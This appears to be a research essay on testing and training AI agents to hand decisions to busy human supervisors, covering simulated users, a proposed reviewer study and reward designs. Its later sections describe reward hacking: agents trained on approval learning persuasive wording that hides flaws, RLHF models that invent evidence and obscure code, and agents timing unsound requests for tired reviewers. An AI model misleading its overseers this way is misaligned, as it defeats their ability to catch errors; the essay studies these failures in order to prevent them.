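The simulated people in these tests never get tired or distracted. HiL-Bench's ask_human tool answers the fiftieth question as reliably as the first, and it answers immediately, while a lead may take all night. Pochampally answered every question in the task setting with the same "yes". The agent then acted on 117 of 120 simple permission requests but on only a third of its questions about timing, because "yes" does not settle whether to act now or tomorrow.

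A simulated user can give sensible replies without behaving like a person over a whole task. For *AppWorld-UL* (2026), reviewers read 312 replies from a simulated user and found only four that were wrong. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models playing users with 451 people on the same tasks. The models were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less often when things went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with people in four countries, found that an agent's success rate could change by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user.

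Some researchers have tried to simulate a less patient user. Turan's simulated tired reviewer follows an assumed formula. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) used a simple model of impatience to train an assistant, then tested the assistant with people. People answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, which the model of impatience did not predict. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough. Simulations can include some impatience, but only tests with people can show whether it matches the impatience of real users.

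More importantly, these tests barely measure whether a request leads a person to the right decision. HiL-Bench does reject vague questions, which *AppWorld-UL* also found to be a weakness in agents. But its simulated person always knows the right answer and can't be talked out of it. If an agent asked about the 300 customers in a way that pushed the lead towards deleting them, the question could still get full marks.

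The studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues do measure what people decide, but their participants had no other work competing for their attention. The researchers also wrote the requests themselves, so the results provide little evidence of how well any particular agent writes them.

Agents' final reports get even less attention. HiL-Bench and *Ask Less, Ask Better* score an agent's work and its questions, but neither checks whether a person reading the final report could tell that something had gone wrong.

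### A proposed test with busy people

A test could cover these omissions by scoring agents on the decisions busy people make. The design below is an untried proposal.

The test would use pairs of jobs that differ in one fact. In one version of the customer-records job, no inactive customer has a support contract. In the other, 300 do, so the plan to delete all inactive customers' records is flawed. The agent receives the plan and the company's records, and may correct the plan, ask about it or go ahead. It writes its own requests and finishes each job with a report. It deletes records only from a copy of the database.

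The reviewers would be people who manage similar work. During the test, they would mainly do something else, such as answering customers' emails, and part of their pay would depend on doing it well. The agent's messages would arrive on their phones, and they would have two minutes to deal with each one. Each reviewer would be responsible for 20 jobs over several days, giving them time to get used to the messages. Two of the jobs would have flawed plans. The reviewers would know that some plans were flawed, but not how many.

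The main score would be the catch rate, which should be calculated over all the flawed plans the agent didn't correct itself, including those it never asked about. Suppose an agent gets 100 flawed plans, corrects 20 itself, and asks reviewers about 50 of the other 80. If the reviewers catch 30, the catch rate is 37.5%. Counting only the 50 plans they saw would raise it to 60%, and an agent could then improve its score by asking only about obvious flaws and staying silent about the rest.

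The results should include the catch rate, the share of sound plans that reviewers refused, and the minutes they spent on each job. Flaws that reviewers notice only in the final report need a separate count, because by then a deletion may be permanent. Reviewers could also answer a short question about what each plan would do. When Hossain and colleagues asked questions like this, people answered 57% correctly after reading a short description of the action and 82% after reading the fullest description. A reviewer who misunderstood a plan needs a clearer message, while one who understood it and approved it anyway may need more time or better reasons to refuse.

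Some reviewers should get the same facts in a plain, fixed format instead of the agent's own words. If they catch as many flaws as the reviewers who read the agent's version, the agent's writing adds nothing, and if they catch more, its writing makes flaws harder to catch.

If 200 reviewers were split evenly between two agents, each agent would be tested on 200 flawed jobs, two per reviewer. The test would then have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 65%, even if each reviewer's two answers tended to be alike. If it took three hours per person, at the $30 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid their annotators, the reviewers would cost $18,000. Developers could afford that before a major release but not after every small change to a model, so they would still need simulated users for everyday comparisons.

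The results would probably be too optimistic, because one job in ten is flawed, probably far more than in ordinary work, and that makes the flaws easier to notice. The reviewers have no real customers to lose, which may make them less careful, and they don't know the company as well as its own staff would. The test would therefore be better for comparing how well two agents help busy people than for predicting how many bad deletions a particular team lead would stop.

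## Training agents to hand off well

Developers can also use a score of how well agents ask to improve them, by training a model to raise it. The simplest way to change how an agent asks is to give it written instructions. A developer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to imitate examples of good behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the most reward. This makes it the most powerful method and also the riskiest, because the behaviour that earns the most reward may not be what the developer wanted.

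### Written instructions

Models are good at following a clear rule about a particular case, as Pochampally's tests showed, but general encouragement to ask is less reliable. Li, Wu and Meng tested this in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) with a small model that answered questions about companies' financial tables. About 16% of the questions were ambiguous, for instance because the year was missing. When told to ask first, the model asked every time. When allowed to choose, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. Larger models would probably do better.

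Giving a model more time to think isn't enough either. In *Act or Escalate?*, longer reasoning helped the small Qwen model only when the prompt also stated how serious a mistake would be.

An agent can also avoid questions by remembering earlier answers. When Zhang and colleagues had agents check each question against users' stored answers, the demand on users' attention fell by another 13% with the same limit on questions. A lead shouldn't have to explain again next month that the company keeps customers with support contracts.

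### Learning from examples

*Act or Escalate?* reports that, after fine-tuning, the small Qwen model chose correctly between acting and escalating in 98% to 100% of cases, including cases about films, which it had not trained on. The training used worked examples about hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments. These showed how to read the likely accuracy from a hint in the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating.

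However, the hint gave the model its accuracy. Without the hint, the model chose correctly only about 84% of the time, because it assumed an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, that tended to be too high. When a mistake counted as four times as bad as escalating, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning had taught it the arithmetic but not how to judge its own accuracy. The agent in the customer-records job gets no hint about how likely it is to be right about "inactive".

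Examples alone did not teach Li and colleagues' model when to ask clarifying questions. After they fine-tuned it on about 1,300 conversations that demonstrated such questions, its answers improved, but it asked no questions in the test.

### Rewarding useful questions

Trinh and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on tasks from HiL-Bench, their benchmark with deliberate gaps in the instructions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had resolved, but nothing for finishing the task.

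Suppose a task has four gaps. An agent that asks five questions and resolves three gaps earns 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75, or 1.45 points. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves all four earns 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 1, or −2.4. The reward therefore discourages asking about everything. But a question that resolves a gap adds 0.55 points and a useless one subtracts only 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever a question has more than about a 15% chance of being useful. A lead answering questions between meetings would probably want a stricter standard.

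Trinh and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized model, on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks. On 30 new tasks of the same type, each version asked more relevant questions, resolved more gaps in the information it was given and passed more tasks. Each also improved on the other type of task, though by less. This suggests the model learned something general about noticing missing information. But every training task had gaps, so the model had no chance to learn when not to ask questions.

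Li and colleagues also included clear questions. Their model earned 0.3 points for asking for clarification when a question was ambiguous, and lost 0.3 for failing to ask when it was ambiguous or for asking when it was clear. A second reward measured how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer according to a fixed copy of the model. This favours "Which period are you asking about?" over "Could you provide more context?", which might only lead the user to rephrase the original question.

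| Rewards, besides one for the answer | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For when to ask and for useful replies | 87% | 26% | 80 |
| For when to ask only | 76% | 17% | 74 |
| For useful replies only | 17% | 4% | 74 |
| Neither | 9% | 4% | 68 |

The model needed to be told when to ask clarifying questions, because rewarding good answers alone produced very few of them. Even the best version would annoy a busy person. Given 1,000 questions, 160 of them ambiguous, it would ask for clarification on 140 of the ambiguous ones and 218 of the clear ones, so about 61% of its requests would be unnecessary.

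The fixed copy also mattered. When Li and colleagues instead let the model they were training judge the value of its own questions, it asked a question in only 23% of the ambiguous cases.

### Counting the person's effort

A question can be relevant and still take too much work to answer. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained a coding agent to work from vague descriptions of software problems, with another model playing the user. A question counted as easy if the user could answer it from a fuller description that the agent had not seen. The agent lost 0.1 points for a question the user could not answer and 0.5 for one that would force the user to investigate, for example by reading code. If all its questions were easy, it gained 0.05.

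| Reward for effort | Questions per task | Good questions per task | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and the small bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties eliminated most of the bad questions but also most of the good ones, and the bonus brought some of the good ones back. After training with the full reward, the agent asked at least one question on every vague task of the type it had trained on, up from half. It still seldom asked when the description was precise.

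*Asking What Matters* measured which missing information most affects programming tasks and which questions users can answer, then used those measurements to build the reward for training a model. The trained model recovered useful information with far fewer questions.

A reward that covers only the next reply can undervalue asking a question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulated the next few turns of the conversation before scoring each possible reply. The score combined the quality of the final result, a penalty for the amount of text and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. On difficult maths problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 16.5%, and the model wrote about 30% less per conversation. The engagement rating suits someone writing a document with an assistant, but it would be a poor reward for an agent whose supervisor wants to spend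 as little time as possible supervising it.

### From simulated users to real ones

Most of these methods use a model in place of the user, because training needs far more conversations than people could supply. Sun and colleagues trained for 200 steps, with 64 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task, for a total of about 100,000 attempts. At two minutes per attempt, a person would need more than 3,400 hours.

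The choice of simulated user makes a large difference. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of an assistant that differed only in the simulated user they trained with. One simulated user was an ordinary model told to act like a person, and another had been fine-tuned on real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the ordinary model did no better than the untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned model won 58%.

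On a separate benchmark of real users' requests, giving the ordinary model real opening messages and personalities such as "impatient" helped, but fine-tuning it helped more. A larger model playing the user hardly helped unless it had also learned from real messages. These were general chats with a small assistant, and people judged which replies they preferred, not whether the replies improved their decisions.

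Role-played users can still be useful. Wu, Galley and colleagues used one to train an assistant, and in a study with 201 people writing documents, the assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

Sun and colleagues also had 33 people with programming experience work through 100 tasks with each of three agents. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants thought the number was about right 79% of the time. They rated it higher than the untrained version (3.75 versus 3.45), even though the two solved almost the same share of problems (71% versus 70%).

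But the trained agent also asked more questions that people found hard to answer, which the reward was supposed to prevent. The researchers partly blame the simulated user's estimates of effort, which did not match people's experience. Some participants said the agent asked too many questions, asked questions that were too general, or kept asking for details they didn't have. Developers should check a simulated user's effort estimates with people before building a reward on them.

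### Weighing the result against attention and harm

None of these rewards includes a separate penalty for a destructive action that the agent takes without asking. A reward for an agent with access to a live database needs one. A simple version is

reward = V − aT − hD

V is the value of the finished task, T is the supervisor's time, and D is the damage from harmful actions that nobody approved, all measured in minutes. The weights a and h set how much T and D count.

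Suppose the customer-records job saves the lead 180 minutes and involves ten decisions. Nine are minor, and each requires an average of one minute of repairs if the agent acts alone. The tenth is the deletion without a backup, which has an expected loss of 120 minutes if the agent acts alone. Each request takes the lead five minutes, and we assume for now that the lead always answers correctly. With both weights at 1, an agent that asks only about the deletion earns 180 − 5 − 9, or 166.

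| Weights | Asks nothing | Asks about the deletion | Asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, h = 1 | 51 | 166 | 130 |
| Attention counts too little (a = 0.1, h = 1) | 51 | 171 | 175 |
| Attention counts too much (a = 30, h = 1) | 51 | 21 | −1,320 |
| Damage counts too little (a = 1, h = 0.02) | 177 | 175 | 130 |

Training favours the agent with the highest reward in each row. That agent asks about everything if attention counts too little, and never asks if attention counts too much or damage too little. The weights do not have to be exact. With h at 1, any value of a between 0.2 and 24 favours the agent that asks only about the deletion, because the deletion is so much riskier than the other decisions.

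The last row shows the most likely mistake. A developer might make it even after giving damage its full weight, because a grader that detects only one in 50 harmful deletions has the same effect as setting h to 0.02. In real work, customers may complain weeks after the agent has received its reward. Developers therefore need to build measurable damage into training jobs.

A lower limit on the total reward can have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues count any total below zero as zero when they update the agent. That does little harm when the worst outcome is an annoying question. But if an agent can destroy data, a wasted afternoon and the loss of the customer database would both count as zero.

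The right weights also depend on the supervisor, since five minutes matter more on a day full of meetings. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains an assistant that receives the penalties as input and learns to maximise its reward under whatever penalties it is given. A company could then raise the penalty for taking up a supervisor's time during a busy week without retraining the model. It would be safer if that setting did not also change the penalty for damage.

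### When the agent learns to win approval

The reward above has a loophole, because D covers only damage that nobody approved. Suppose the deletion would destroy the 300 paying customers' records, causing 40 hours of repairs, and the grader counts the job as done once the records are gone. The agent earns 180 − 5 = 175 if the lead approves, and −5 if the lead refuses and the job stops. Over many jobs, training would reinforce whatever wording gets a "yes", such as mentioning the backup but not its expiry date.

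Counting damage whether or not the lead approved it closes this loophole. The approved deletion would then earn 180 − 5 − 2,400, or −2,225, and the agent would score higher if the lead refused. But the agent may also become reluctant to take risky actions that the person understands and wants, so the developer has to decide in advance what the simulated supervisor wants and count only departures from that as damage.

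*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the underlying problem using older models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers people are likely to rate highly. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

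| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers caught before | Wrong answers caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, based on people's judgements of similar answers | +6 points | 59% | 35% |
| Reading, based on general chat preferences | +9 points | 53% | 30% |
| Programming, based on the two simplest tests | +14 points | 70% | 52% |

After training, judges approved more of the models' work, but the work was correct barely more often. The judges did not become careless; they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

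The trained models had become better at appearing correct. On the reading task, they selected or invented evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, their code was harder to read, so judges relied on a few tests they wrote themselves. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the judge's tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the judge's first test.

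The rewards imitated human judgement but did not come from these judges, so the models learned to mislead people whose judgements they had not been trained on. A detection method that worked almost perfectly on a model trained to misbehave on purpose was hardly better than guessing on these models. The exact figures may not apply to current models, which are much more capable and trained differently. But if a reward depends on how work looks to a hurried person, a model can still increase its reward by exploiting that person's blind spots. Approval requests are especially vulnerable to this because supervisors often spend only seconds on them.

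### What to reward instead

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Those models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. This is some evidence that rewarding correctness helps, but that reward applies only to the agent's work, and other rewards could cover its handoffs.

| What to reward or change | Status | How an agent could exploit it |
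|---|---|---|
| Correct work | Tried by Wen and colleagues | Exploit errors in the answer key |
| Correct decisions by the person | Proposal for approval requests | Tell the person what to answer |
| Reports that help readers find planted flaws | Proposal for agents' reports | Leave easy flaws or list every possible doubt |
| Simulated reviewers who get tired | Impatient users tried in training, tired reviewers only in simulations of fixed policies | Save unsound requests until the reviewer stops reading |

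Training could reward the agent for the reviewer's correct decisions, giving it a point each time the reviewer approves a sound request or refuses an unsound one. This can still reward persuasion. Suppose one request in ten is unsound. An agent that always wins approval would earn the point 90% of the time. A more informative agent, whose reviewers catch 60% of the unsound requests but wrongly refuse 10% of the sound ones, would earn it only 87% of the time, so training would favour the persuasive agent.

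Giving sound and unsound requests equal weight fixes this. The persuasive agent would score 50%, the average of 100% and 0%, and the informative one would score 75%. As in the proposed test with busy people, the score must also include unsound actions the agent took without asking.

An agent that knows the right answer could earn full marks by telling the reviewer what to choose, but doing the same when it is wrong would mislead the reviewer. Some training jobs should therefore give the agent a mistaken belief and attach records that let the reviewer discover the mistake, so that the agent scores higher by making its claims easy to check.

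To train an agent to write reports that expose flaws, the developer would plant a flaw in a job, such as phone orders stored in a system the agent can't open. The developer would then reward the agent if someone who reads its report for one minute finds the problem. The agent would earn the reward for writing "I counted only orders placed on the website" but not for "12,000 inactive records deleted."

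This reward could also encourage an agent to leave flaws for readers to find, so fixing a flaw must always earn more points than disclosing it. The agent might earn 1 point for a correct result, 0.5 for a flaw that the reader finds because of the report, and nothing for one that the reader misses. The reader should also lose points for suspecting sound work, because otherwise listing thirty doubts would be a safe way to expose every flaw. The planted flaws need to vary too, because an agent that learned to mention phone orders in every report would otherwise do well in training but be no help with anything else.

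Training with a simulated reviewer who never tires makes extra requests look less harmful than they are, because the reward leaves out the dangers that a tired reviewer would miss later. Turan's simulation compared policies using a simulated reviewer who tires, but it did not train an agent. Researchers have trained assistants with related simulated users, such as the one in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, which models impatience. *ProPerSim* (2025) trains a home assistant on a simulated user's feedback about whether its suggestions suit the person and come at a good time.

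Rewarding an agent for approval while training it with a simulated reviewer who tires would be worse than not simulating tiredness at all. The agent could learn to send harmless requests first and the unsound one last, when the reviewer is least likely to catch it. If the agent were instead penalized for all damage, including damage from approved requests, it would have a reason to send the most important request while the reviewer was still reading.

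Suh and colleagues' results suggest that telling a model to act tired won't be enough to simulate a tired reviewer. A simulated reviewer would be more realistic if it learned from records of real supervisors, including their answers to seeded checks on quiet and busy days. A company would need the supervisors' consent to train on those records, since that goes beyond using them to check whether requests are clear.

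Even then, an agent could learn the habits of one simulated reviewer. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-played users did much worse with a simulated user trained on real messages, while the assistant trained with that simulated user also did well with role-played ones. Developers should therefore test a trained agent with a reviewer that wasn't used in its training before testing it with busy people.
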